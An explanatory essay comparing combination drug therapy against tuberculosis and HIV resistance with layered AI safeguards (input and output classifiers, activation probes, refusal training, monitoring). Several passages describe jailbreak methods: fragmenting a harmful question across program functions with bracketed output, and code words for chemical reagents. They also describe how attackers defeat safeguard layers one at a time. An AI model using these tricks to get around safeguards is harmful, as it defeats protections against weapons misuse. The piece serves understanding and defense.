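# Combination therapy as a model for layered defenses against AI jailbreaks and misuse

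## What is being compared, and what does the comparison claim?

Combination therapy treats an infection with two or more drugs at once, each able to suppress the microbe by itself. Doctors use it against tuberculosis and HIV, largely because single drugs kept failing. The patient improved for a while, then the microbe changed and the drug stopped working. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have a problem that looks similar. They train a model to refuse help with building a chemical weapon, and people reword the request until some version gets an answer. The remedy looks similar too. Developers stack several safeguards, so a request that gets past one still has to get past the others. How much of the medical experience carries over is an open question.

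Drug resistance is a microbe's ability to survive and multiply despite a drug that would normally stop it. It usually starts with a mutation, an error in copying the microbe's genes. Bacteria and viruses reproduce in enormous numbers, each copy has a small chance of a mutation, and a few mutations stop the drug from working, for instance by altering the protein it binds to. The drug then kills the mutant's competitors, and the mutant's descendants take over. Under monotherapy, which is treatment with a single drug, one such mutation can be enough for the infection to persist. Under combination therapy, a mutant that survives drug A is still exposed to drug B, so the infection persists only if some microbe resists both. Resistance also often slows a microbe's growth when the drug is absent, since the altered protein may do its ordinary job less well. Biologists call this loss of growth a fitness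 cost.

On the AI side, the prompt is what changes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers built it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a subject area, and it worries developers more because whoever finds one can reuse it for many questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes two kinds of rewording that beat the company's earlier defenses. In one, attackers split a harmful question into harmless fragments, each returned by a different function in a computer program, and told the model to assemble the question and write its answer with brackets between the letters. In the other, they had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings".

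These tricks have something like a fitness cost, because a model that has to handle riddles and odd formatting gives worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss by applying two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The difference between the attacks is probably the more important result, because it suggests that a patient attacker can look for one that reduces accuracy less.

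### One request on its way through the layers

Suppose a user asks for instructions to make a chemical weapon. In a fully layered system, an input classifier checks the request first. This is a separate and usually smaller model that scores the request and blocks it if the score is too high. If the request passes, the guarded model may still refuse because of its refusal training. Unlike the other layers, refusal training doesn't involve a separate program, because the same network that would write the answer produces the refusal.

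If the model does start to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop the answer partway. It checks only the answer, which is why the code words "food flavorings" worked. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request, and the code words are much easier to spot next to the prompt that set them up. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier scores the prompt alone, then the growing answer in batches of tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time.

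An activation probe can run alongside. This is a small, cheap classifier that reads the guarded model's internal signals (its activations) in place of the text. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted on examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. During training Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over a window of consecutive tokens, because otherwise one token with a freak activation could condemn a whole conversation.

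Monitoring is the last layer. Staff and automated tools review stored conversations and account behaviour after the answer has gone out, and they ban accounts or repair the safeguard that failed. Because the answer has already been delivered, monitoring only affects later attempts.

The blocking layers combine by a simple rule. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, write it down for a system with an input and an output classifier. The user receives the model's answer $m(q)$ to a request $q$ only when

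$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad \text{and} \quad f_r(m(q)) < t_r$$

and receives nothing otherwise. Here $f_q$ and $f_r$ are the two classifiers' scores, from 0 to 1, and $t_q$ and $t_r$ are thresholds that the developer picks. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests and also causes more false refusals, meaning blocks on harmless ones. The threshold is thus a little like a dose, with false refusals as the side effect that limits it.

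Two classifiers in a row do not always amount to two layers. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues arranged theirs as a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens everything and an expensive second stage examines only what the first flags. A harmful request that the first stage misses therefore never reaches the second. In drug terms, this is a second drug that reaches only the microbes the first drug has already detected. To compensate, the developers made the first stage very sensitive, which is workable because a flag there leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. In one version, about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage. Their final design uses a probe as the first stage and a probe together with an external classifier as the second. It costs less than a fortieth of what the exchange classifier alone had cost, and in a trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges,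 compared with 0.38% for the previous year's system. Lower costs and fewer flags also matter for protection, because a developer is more likely to keep a cheap and unobtrusive safeguard running for all users.

### What developers deploy in late 2026

Anthropic offers one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations with a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, explains that the company chose a wide safety margin for its cyber classifiers because the model had become better at hacking, and accepted that they would continue to block some benign work. When Fable 5's biology safeguards block a query, the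 system "falls back" to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these fallbacks by about 85%.

The classifiers also change in response to attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about this technique, so the figure is comparable to a drug's success rate against last year's strain. It is limited evidence of how well the classifier would block a new technique.

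OpenAI uses much the same stack. Against cyber abuse, it combines refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", its term for monitoring and the action that follows. With GPT-5.6 it added activation classifiers, its counterpart to Anthropic's probes. The potential harm from misuse had grown by the time OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the card, quotes the company's finding that both new models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

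The evidence for Google DeepMind is older. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues listed it among the developers that had pledged to deploy similar defenses soon, but this does not establish which defenses protect its current models.

A recent case at OpenAI shows how one layer can make up for a weakness in another. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested variants of the model with different safeguards switched on and off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, surprisingly, an early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, although comparable early versions of previous models had refused such requests. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of them, so the classifiers were apparently blocking requests that the model's own training no longer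 led it to refuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

That is roughly what a doctor hopes for from a second drug. But it is an easy case, because SecureBio's account covers a fixed set of requests, not an attacker who rewrites them after each failure. Refusal training, the weak layer here, also seems able to weaken from one release to the next. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had to adjust both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors.

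### Defense in depth, and what medicine adds

Engineers call the stacking of barriers defense in depth, and McKenzie and colleagues trace its use in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses the phrase as a heading, and the layers it describes include sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off environment. The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason put forward in 1990 to explain accidents. Each barrier is a slice of cheese with holes in it. A hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up, so even mediocre barriers provide decent protection when there are enough of them and their holes fall in different places.

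The picture works well for accidents, such as a faulty valve, because nothing in an accident is looking for the holes. Microbes under treatment do in effect search for them, through mutation and selection, and jailbreakers search on purpose. The medical comparison therefore adds an opponent that changes in response to the barrier. Security researchers have long studied such opponents. They call an attack adaptive if it is designed or revised against the particular defense under test, and Cunningham and colleagues open their paper by remarking that adversaries typically find ways around defenses that used to work. Medicine can offer something narrower and perhaps more useful, which is decades of experience with stacked barriers under this sort of pressure, including the circumstances in which adding another barrier helped very little.

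The comparison pairs the two sides as follows.

| In a patient | In a guarded AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Safeguard | A classifier that scores every request |
| Mutation | Change of prompt | Scattering a question through a computer program |
| Resistant strain | Working jailbreak | A wording that gets an answer and that others can copy |
| Missed dose | Gap in coverage | An access route on which the classifier is off |

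The comparison between combination therapy and layered AI safeguards is a hypothesis. The success of combined drugs doesn't show that combined safeguards work. For one thing, a person can study a refusal and plan the next attempt, which a bacterium cannot do. Combination therapy slows resistance when the drugs work by independent mechanisms, act at the same time, and reach the microbe because the patient takes them. If the comparison holds, layered safeguards should be strong only where the matching conditions are met. This gives three yes-or-no questions to ask about any particular system.

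1. Does each layer take a different trick to defeat? In medicine the bad case is cross-resistance, where one change in the microbe defeats two or more drugs. The good case has a simple arithmetic called Bliss independence: if two treatments act independently, the share surviving both is the product of the shares surviving each. Suppose refusal training alone lets through 10% of harmful requests and an output classifier alone lets through 5%. Together they should let through 0.5%. Researchers can compare that prediction with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. Designers already disagree about how to avoid overlap. Cunningham and colleagues want the classifier to see the request, because context exposes code words. McKenzie and colleagues hid the request from theirs, so that a string which fools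 the input classifier cannot fool the second classifier as well.

2. Must an attacker beat all the layers at the same time? Drugs lose much of their joint effect under effective monotherapy, a time or a part of the body in which only one drug of the combination is at work. The microbe can then acquire its resistances one by one. The matching worry is an attacker who can work on a single safeguard in isolation, solve it, and move on to the next with the first solution in hand.

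3. Are all the layers on, at full strength, for everyone? Doctors speak of adherence, which is how fully and regularly a patient takes the prescribed drugs. Its counterpart is coverage, the share of users, access routes, subjects and requests on which a safeguard runs at full strength. Some gaps are deliberate. Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for approved organizations, so for those users the answer is no by design, and the protection rests more heavily on the vetting.

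## Why does giving several drugs at once slow resistance?

Combination therapy became standard because tuberculosis often became resistant when doctors treated it with one drug. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and in the 1940s it killed more young adults in Europe and North America than anything else. In January 1947 the British Medical Research Council (MRC) began a trial of streptomycin, the first antibiotic useful against it. The patients were between 15 and 30 years old and had severe disease in both lungs. All of them got bed rest, the usual treatment, and some, chosen at random, also got streptomycin.

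Streptomycin helped at first. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004), a memoir by the doctor who coordinated the trial at one London hospital, reports that after six months 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients had died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. The gap barely grew over the next six months, when 8 more patients died in the streptomycin group and 9 more in the other. Crofton watched patients improve and then often get worse as their bacilli (the rod-shaped bacteria that cause tuberculosis) became resistant. *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (Bignall, Clegg and colleagues, 1950) reports that 35 of 41 cases in the MRC trial yielded strains more than ten times as resistant as a reference strain, usually within two months. The MRC had planned six months of daily streptomycin but stopped after four.

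Some tuberculosis bacilli were resistant to streptomycin before the first injection, so the drug can't have caused their resistance. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) reports counts that the bacteriologist Marjorie Pyle made from sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. At the start of treatment, about 1 bacillus in 88,750 could grow despite streptomycin. After five weeks it was 1 in 367, a rise of about 240 times. Bignall and colleagues concluded that mutation produces a few resistant bacilli all the time, and that treatment kills off the sensitive majority around them. D. A. Mitchison, one of Bignall's co-authors, found that the number of resistant bacilli rose even while the total was falling, so the death of sensitive bacilli couldn't fully explain the growing resistant share.

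The MRC's second trial, in 1948, tested streptomycin and para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), separately and together. As Leeming-Latham describes in *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015), eleven hospital centres recruited three groups of patients, who received streptomycin, PAS or both. After 120 days, 70% of cases treated with streptomycin alone had streptomycin-resistant bacilli, compared with at most 9% of those treated with both drugs, although a later trial showed that this effect depended on the dose of PAS. Crofton notes that bacilli also became resistant to PAS when patients took it alone. Adding PAS therefore made streptomycin resistance much less common even though PAS was itself vulnerable to resistance.

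Doctors were routinely combining the two drugs by the end of 1951. The next drug, isoniazid, was cheap and came as a tablet, but when given alone it also led to resistance in 70% of cases within three months. In 1953 the MRC's committee advised doctors never to treat tuberculosis with only one drug.

### Counting the resistant bacilli

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that 1 bacillus in $10^5$ resists any given drug, which is roughly what Pyle counted for streptomycin. Suppose also that each drug takes a separate mutation to defeat, and that having one of these mutations makes the others neither more nor less likely. Then the shares multiply, as they would for safeguards that fail independently. The expected number of bacilli resistant to all of $k$ drugs is

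$$N \times (10^{-5})^k$$

where $N$ is the number of bacilli in the patient. In a severe case, with cavities in the lungs, Kerantzas and Jacobs put $N$ between $10^8$ and $10^{10}$.

| Drugs given | Share of bacilli resistant to all of them | Expected number among $10^8$ | Expected number among $10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in $10^5$ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Two | 1 in $10^{10}$ | 0.01 | 1 |
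| Three | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |

Bacilli resistant to a single drug are almost certainly present before treatment starts. With two drugs, the worst cases might still contain a bacillus resistant to both. This is a good argument for a third drug, since only about one in 100,000 of those cases would contain a bacillus resistant to all three. The third drug also helped patients whose infections were resistant from the outset. When triple therapy began, 1 to 3% of infections already resisted any given one of the drugs, and those patients would still get two that worked. Streptomycin, PAS and isoniazid together brought relapse rates as low as 4% in patients treated for one to two years.

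The calculation is rough, partly because it applies streptomycin's figure to every drug. *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* gives mutation rates of $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ per cell division for isoniazid and $3.2 \times 10^{-9}$ for rifampicin, the two main tuberculosis drugs today. For a third drug, cycloserine, the rate is about $10^{-11}$. One possible reason is that cycloserine blocks two essential proteins, so it would act somewhat like two drugs in one molecule. Another is that very few mutations can produce resistance to it. For the four drugs that patients now usually start with, *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance* puts the theoretical risk of a bacillus resistant to all of them at about $10^{-25}$.

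Numbers like these are too optimistic. Multiplying two mutation rates gives the chance that both mutations occur in the same cell division, and that is indeed negligible. For ordinary *E. coli* bacteria and another pair of drugs, *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* puts it at $5.0 \times 10^{-18}$. But nothing requires both mutations to happen at once. A bacillus can acquire resistance to drug A early in the infection, months before anyone diagnoses it, and leave thousands of descendants, any of which can then acquire resistance to drug B. The chance that a patient ends up with a doubly resistant bacillus this way is roughly

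$$p \approx D_A \times \mu_B$$

where $D_A$ is the number of cell divisions that A-resistant bacilli have gone through and $\mu_B$ is the rate of mutation to B-resistance.

Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2011) modeled this process mathematically in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy*. Multiplying $10^{10}$ bacilli by their mutation rate for isoniazid, $2.25 \times 10^{-8}$, would give 225 resistant bacilli at diagnosis. The average in their model is about 5,000, because early mutants have had time to multiply and because the immune system kills many bacilli, so it takes more divisions to reach a given population. Producing 5,000 resistant bacilli takes at least about 5,000 divisions. At their mutation rate for rifampicin, $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$, those divisions alone would produce a doubly resistant bacillus in about 1 patient in 60,000.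 In the full model, the risk before treatment is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times earlier estimates.

This estimate comes from a model because nobody had measured the rate in patients directly, and the risk is still small. The formula seems more important than the exact number. Resistance to both drugs mostly arises in two steps, so the risk depends heavily on how much the microbes resistant to one drug multiply before some become resistant to the other.

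### Keeping a partly resistant virus from multiplying

The counting argument is less reassuring for HIV, which shows why this intermediate stage matters so much. According to Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, the virus makes about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ copying errors per letter of its genetic code each generation, and in a long-infected patient it enters about $10^8$ new cells a day. With $10^{-5}$ as a round figure for the chance of one particular change, a given single mutant appears about 1,000 times a day. A given double mutant appears about once in 100 days, but there are so many possible pairs that many double mutants appear every day. A given triple mutant would take about 27,000 years to appear if all three changes had to happen in one step.

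This argument for three drugs has the same gap as the tuberculosis calculation. It doesn't explain what stops a virus with one resistance mutation from spreading through the body. If that virus could spread, there would soon be $10^8$ newly infected cells a day carrying the mutation, and the next mutation would also arise 1,000 times a day. Three drugs would then delay resistance by weeks or months instead of millennia.

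If HIV becomes resistant to one of three drugs, the other two still stop it. Whether an infection grows depends on the reproduction number $R$, the average number of new cells that each infected cell infects. The infection grows when $R$ is above one and shrinks when it is below one. Perelson and Ribeiro put $R$ at about 8 for untreated HIV early in an infection. Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*, explain the reasoning behind triple therapy, which doctors introduced in 1995. Each of the three drugs is strong enough to bring $R$ below one on its own, and a mutation that defeats one class of drug leaves the other classes working.

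To see how this plays out, suppose each drug blocks 90% of new infections and the drugs act independently. Then

$$R = 8 \times 0.1^{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of drugs that still work on the virus in question. Under one drug, $R$ is 0.8 for the ordinary virus and 8 for a resistant mutant, so the mutant takes over. Under three drugs, $R$ is 0.008 for the ordinary virus and 0.08 for a virus resistant to one of them. The mutant now does ten times better than its competitors and still dies out. Each cell it infects leads on average to $R/(1-R)$ further infected cells before the line ends, which here is about 0.09, so there are almost no descendants in which a second mutation could occur. Even a virus resistant to two of the drugs has an $R$ of only 0.8. Real drugs are messier than this, and Feder and colleagues caution that it isn't straightforward to work out how far three drugs together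 lower $R$.

Results from the first HIV drugs fit the one-drug half of this calculation. Nearly all patients on them developed resistant virus within six months, and some within weeks. Feder and colleagues reproduce the case of a patient on the drug AZT alone, whose virus fell below the detection limit and then began to rebound in week 16. We would expect this pattern if AZT pushed $R$ below one for the original virus but not for a mutant.

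Pleuni Pennings, one of Feder's co-authors, had earlier questioned whether three drugs keep every virus with a single resistance mutation to fewer than one copy per generation. In *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (2012), she points out that triple therapy sometimes fails while the virus is resistant to only one drug, which shouldn't happen on the strict version of the argument. She proposes instead that combinations work mainly by shrinking the virus population, so that fewer mutations occur, and by making each mutant less likely to get established. In her model, fitted to clinical data, a resistant virus leaves about 1.54 copies per generation when the patient takes nevirapine alone, and about 1.017 on triple therapy.

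Over 43 generations, or about eleven weeks, unchecked growth at 1.54 would turn one virus into roughly a hundred million, while growth at 1.017 would produce only two. A mutant that only just replaces itself usually dies out by chance before then. So combination therapy can probably be useful without meeting the strict condition that $R$ be below one for every partly resistant virus. A drug that only slows the mutant also helps, though the virus could still become fully resistant.

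### When resistance has a price

So far the mutants have paid nothing for their resistance. Often they do pay, through the fitness cost of the mutation, and this keeps resistant microbes rare before treatment. Mutation keeps producing them, the ordinary microbes keep outgrowing them, and their share settles at about

$$f \approx \frac{\mu}{c}$$

where $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $c$ is the fraction of growth lost. With the values Pennings uses for HIV, $\mu = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a cost of 5%, about 1 virus in 1,000 would be resistant before the first pill. A cost of 50% would make it 1 in 10,000.

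Resistance mutations can also slow a microbe's replication, and these effects can accumulate. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024) assumes in its model that they multiply, so two mutations that each slow replication by 10% leave the microbe at 81% of its normal rate. A microbe resistant to several drugs would then compete poorly where the drugs are absent.

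Resistance mutations vary greatly in how much they slow a pathogen's growth. Feder and colleagues say the most common mutation against the HIV drug lamivudine slows the virus enough that it is unlikely to be present before treatment. Colijn and colleagues cite evidence that some mutations against isoniazid and rifampicin, including a well-known one against isoniazid, slow the bacillus little or not at all. They also note that a further mutation can sometimes restore growth without removing the resistance.

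The MRC tested early on whether fitness cost could slow resistance without a second drug. Bignall and colleagues reasoned that resistant bacilli were rare before treatment perhaps because they were at a disadvantage, and so might die out if patients took breaks from streptomycin. They randomly assigned 45 patients to four schedules. Two groups got the drug in alternate weeks or alternate months, and the other two got it daily at a lower dose, so that everyone would receive the same total over six months. The breaks made no detectable difference to when resistance appeared or how strong it became. In one patient, resistant bacilli first appeared 20 days into a break.

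Traces of streptomycin may have lingered in the body during the breaks, and 45 patients are too few to rule out a small benefit. But in the trial that combined streptomycin with PAS, patients who got streptomycin only every third day developed no resistance to it. The schedules differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but adding a second drug evidently did far more to prevent resistance than taking breaks did.

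### Two drugs, or just more drug?

Giving a patient two drugs instead of one changes at least two things. The microbe needs two mutations to resist both drugs, and the patient takes more medicine. The MRC trials don't separate these effects. An experiment by Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021), reported in *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*, comes closer to doing so.

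They simulated a hospital on plastic plates. Each well held growth medium and represented a patient, who was infected if the well also contained *E. coli*. They tested each treatment in four replicate hospitals of 94 patients each. Every day a robot transferred a little liquid from each well to a fresh plate with new antibiotics, replaced about a fifth of the patients with new admissions, and carried bacteria between some wells to imitate infection. The team used a strain that mutates about 100 times faster than normal so that resistance had a reasonable chance of evolving in such small populations.

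The drugs were streptomycin, which disrupts protein production, and nalidixic acid, which disrupts the handling of DNA. Mutations that make bacteria resistant to one don't make them resistant to the other. The team compared both drugs together, each drug alone, and no treatment. They also tested two strategies that use both drugs but never in the same patient at the same time. In cycling, the whole hospital switched drugs every two days. In mixing, each patient got one of the two drugs at random each day. The team used each drug at twice its minimal inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that stops sensitive bacteria from growing.

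In the runs where no resistant bacteria came in from outside, the combination cleared every infection over 40 days. Cycling and mixing did about equally well, worse than the combination but better than either single drug. Using two drugs therefore helped somewhat, and having both act on the same bacteria at the same time helped much more. Doubly resistant bacteria never emerged and spread. This surprised the team, because earlier work had identified a pair of mutations that gives strong resistance to both drugs while barely reducing fitness. The bacteria had mostly acquired other mutations, which may combine badly. If so, the combination may have done slightly better here than it would with other drugs or strains.

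Angst and colleagues conclude that combinations have an advantage because bacteria need several mutations to resist them, not because the total dose is higher. The team repeated the combination treatment with the drugs at 1× and 0.5× MIC, and after five transfers found no double resistance where both drugs were at 1× MIC or more. Measured in multiples of the MIC, two drugs at 1× each add up to the same total as one drug at 2×, the dose at which single-drug treatment had let resistance spread. The conclusion seems mostly right, though the low-dose runs were short and didn't include single drugs for a direct comparison. Below 1× MIC, the protection weakened and bacteria with low-level double resistance appeared, although even sensitive bacteria can grow at such concentrations.

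Nyhoegen and colleagues approached the same question with a mathematical model in which the total dose stays fixed, so a second drug means less of the first. Combinations almost always did better at limiting resistance even then. The exceptions involve drugs with steep dose–response curves, whose effect collapses once the dose falls a little. A simple curve shows why. Let a drug's effect at dose $x$ be

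$$E(x) = \frac{x^{\kappa}}{1 + x^{\kappa}}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means a steeper curve. Halving the dose from 1 to 0.5 leaves two-thirds of the effect if $\kappa = 1$, but only about 6% if $\kappa = 5$. Two half-doses of steep drugs can therefore be much weaker than one full dose. The model also showed little gain from a third or fourth drug, and sometimes a loss, unless the microbe mutates quickly. Adding drugs is thus not free even when side effects are left out of the account, because at some point each one becomes too weak to do its part.

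In Angst and colleagues' laboratory hospital, the combination failed most clearly when some patients arrived with bacteria already resistant to both drugs. It was then no longer significantly better than cycling or mixing, and double resistance spread under every strategy. Arrivals with bacteria resistant to only one drug made little difference, and the combination still performed best. This is because combining drugs makes it hard for a fully resistant microbe to arise, but has no effect on one that has already arisen elsewhere.

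It may also help to explain why results from hospitals are less impressive than those for HIV and tuberculosis. Angst and colleagues cite two analyses that pooled clinical trials of common hospital antibiotics. Most of the trials compared a penicillin-type drug alone with such a drug plus one from another family. Neither analysis found that the combination reduced the emergence of resistance. Few of the trials were designed to measure resistance, so they are weak evidence that combinations fail, but they are a good reason not to assume that two drugs work better than one in every infection.

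### Where the three conditions come from

The calculations above assume that the drugs have independent mechanisms, that they act at the same time, and that patients take them as prescribed. We can work out what happens when one of these assumptions is false.

Multiplying the shares is valid only if each drug takes a separate mutation to defeat. Suppose a single mutation defeats two drugs (cross-resistance), and that it is a thousand times rarer than ordinary resistance, at 1 bacillus in $10^8$. A severe tuberculosis case with $10^{10}$ bacilli would contain about 100 bacilli with this mutation, compared with one that had acquired two separate mutations, so even a rare cross-resistance mutation would account for most of the risk. This is why doctors choose HIV drugs so that a mutation against one doesn't protect the virus from the others. Bliss independence doesn't rule out cross-resistance,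 because it describes how many microbes survive two drugs. Two drugs could follow it against sensitive microbes and still share a mutation that defeats both. Nyhoegen and colleagues therefore assume separately in their model that there is no cross-resistance.

Drugs that act at the same time slow resistance because each can kill bacilli that resist the others before those bacilli multiply. Take two drugs, each of which 1 bacillus in $10^5$ resists, and a patient with $10^{10}$ bacilli. If the doctor gives both from the start, about one bacillus survives. If the doctor instead gives drug A alone and switches to drug B only after A fails, the infection may have grown back to $10^{10}$ bacilli by then, all of them resistant to A and about 100,000 of them also resistant to B. The outcome is worse because the A-resistant bacilli could multiply while no drug was acting on them. They get the same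 opportunity during effective monotherapy, when only one drug of a combination is working, even if the prescription lists three.

Adherence matters because $R$ depends on how much of the drug reaches the microbe. In the laboratory hospital, even sensitive bacteria could grow at half the MIC. If a patient stops taking all the drugs, $R$ goes back above one for the whole population, which regrows and produces new mutants before the next round of treatment. Crofton moved to Edinburgh in 1952 and spent years tracing why drug treatment failed there. The causes were patients not taking their drugs and resistance from badly chosen treatment. Once his team had dealt with both, it reported curing every patient with tuberculosis of the lungs, though other doctors didn't believe the figures for several years.

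## When does combination therapy fail?

Most tuberculosis programmes do worse than Crofton's team did in Edinburgh. Kerantzas and Jacobs put the typical cure rate for new cases treated with four drugs over six months at 85%, and the best achievable rate at about 98%. HIV also became resistant to three-drug treatment in many patients in the 1990s and 2000s.

Feder and colleagues suggest asking four questions when a multi-drug treatment fails against a microbe, tumour or weed: whether all the drugs work, whether there is cross-resistance, whether drug levels differ from place to place, and whether they change over time. Missed doses are an obvious reason for levels to change over time, but even a patient who never misses one can have parts of the body that only one drug reaches.

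### One change that defeats two drugs

Two drugs can attack different parts of a microbe and still have a common weakness. Many bacteria have efflux pumps, proteins that push foreign molecules back out of the cell, and one pump may expel several unrelated drugs. Castro, Borrell and Gagneux (2020), in *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, describe mutations in a gene called Rv0678 that make the tuberculosis bacillus produce more of one pump. The extra pumping protects it from bedaquiline, a new drug, and clofazimine, an old leprosy drug that doctors now use against highly resistant tuberculosis. One mutation can therefore make both drugs fail in a patient who takes them together. Such mutations have arisen repeatedly in southern Africa and passed between patients.

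A shared target has the same effect. Isoniazid and ethionamide both act on the protein encoded by the gene inhA, and a bacillus that overproduces this protein resists both, presumably because there is too much of it for either drug to block. Cross-resistance is also common within families of HIV drugs, such as the non-nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitors (NNRTIs), which include nevirapine and efavirenz. Von Wyl, Klimkait and colleagues (2013), in *Adherence as a Predictor of the Development of Class-Specific Resistance Mutations*, note that a virus resistant to one of the older NNRTIs almost always resists the others too.

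Tuberculosis is a favourable case for combination therapy because, according to Castro and colleagues, nobody has yet observed tuberculosis bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other bacteria. Many other species exchange genes and can pick up resistance to several drugs in one transfer. The calculation that supports using three drugs against tuberculosis is therefore less reliable for these species.

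Even when defeating each drug takes a separate mutation, the mutations may not be independent. Some bacteria have defects in DNA repair that make them mutate 10 to 1,000 times faster than normal. These bacteria, called mutators, can make up as much as 30% of a natural population. In such a population, a bacterium that has become resistant to drug A is probably a mutator, so it is also more likely than average to become resistant to drug B. Suppose 10% of the bacteria mutate 100 times faster than the rest. They then produce about 92% of the A-resistant mutants. Bacteria resistant to both drugs arise about 1,000 times as often as they would without mutators, whereas multiplying the population's average mutation rates for the two drugs would predict only about 120 times as often.

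*Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* reports an experiment that exposed populations of *E. coli* to rifampicin, nalidixic acid or both, doubling the dose every day for six days. The dose was too low to stop ordinary bacteria until the fifth day, so mutants had time to appear. No population made up only of ordinary bacteria became resistant to both drugs under the combination. When mutators, which have unusually high mutation rates, made up 6% to 30% of the starting population, between 23% and 62% of the populations exposed to antibiotics became resistant to both drugs, depending on the treatment and the share of mutators.

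Double resistance arose more often under a single drug than under both. Resistance to the drug in use let the mutators multiply, and some of their descendants then became resistant by chance to a drug they had not been exposed to. The combination still suppressed resistance overall better than the other treatments. But in the team's simulations, doubly resistant bacteria took over the population only under the combination, because only the combination gave them an advantage over singly resistant ones. Most of the doubly resistant bacteria that the team sequenced also had mutations affecting efflux pumps. These mutations were probably not essential, since simulations without them gave similar results.

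Doctors don't raise doses this slowly, so these percentages don't apply to patients. But bacteria might get a similar opportunity in a part of the body that the drugs reach late or only in small amounts.

### Places and times with only one drug at work

Triple therapy for HIV has failed even where no single mutation defeats two of the drugs. In *Incidence of resistance in a double-blind study*, Kempf, King and colleagues (2004) examined resistance in a trial of 653 previously untreated patients, 327 of whom took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Feder and colleagues reanalyzed the results and found resistant virus in 79 of those 327 patients (24%) within two years. About half of the cases appeared in the second year, so mutants present before treatment can't account for all of them.

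Most of these viruses were only partly resistant. In 35 patients the virus resisted one drug, in 36 it resisted two, and in 8 it resisted all three. This is odd, because the other two drugs should have suppressed a virus that resisted only one. All 35 singly resistant viruses resisted lamivudine, and 35 of the 36 doubly resistant ones resisted lamivudine and nelfinavir. The trial didn't track the order in which mutations arose within each patient, but this pattern strongly suggests that resistance to lamivudine came first, then nelfinavir, then stavudine.

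Lamivudine resistance may come first because it arises by mutation more often. Feder and colleagues checked this against a database of virus samples from 6,717 people whose triple therapy had stopped suppressing the virus. With combinations that included lamivudine and a protease inhibitor (the drug class that includes nelfinavir), lamivudine resistance came first more often than expected from the mutation rates.

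The order also changed when lamivudine was combined with different drugs. In a South African study, patients took it with AZT and efavirenz. Of the 21 patients whose virus was resistant to only one drug, 19 had resistance to efavirenz and 2 to lamivudine. Lamivudine thus seems to fail first when combined with nelfinavir and second when combined with efavirenz, so the order can't depend on lamivudine alone.

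Feder and colleagues consider two explanations, both of which involve effective monotherapy. One is that some drugs last longer than others after a missed dose. Once a patient stops taking a drug, its concentration falls roughly as

$$C(t) = C_{\max} \times 2^{-t/h}$$

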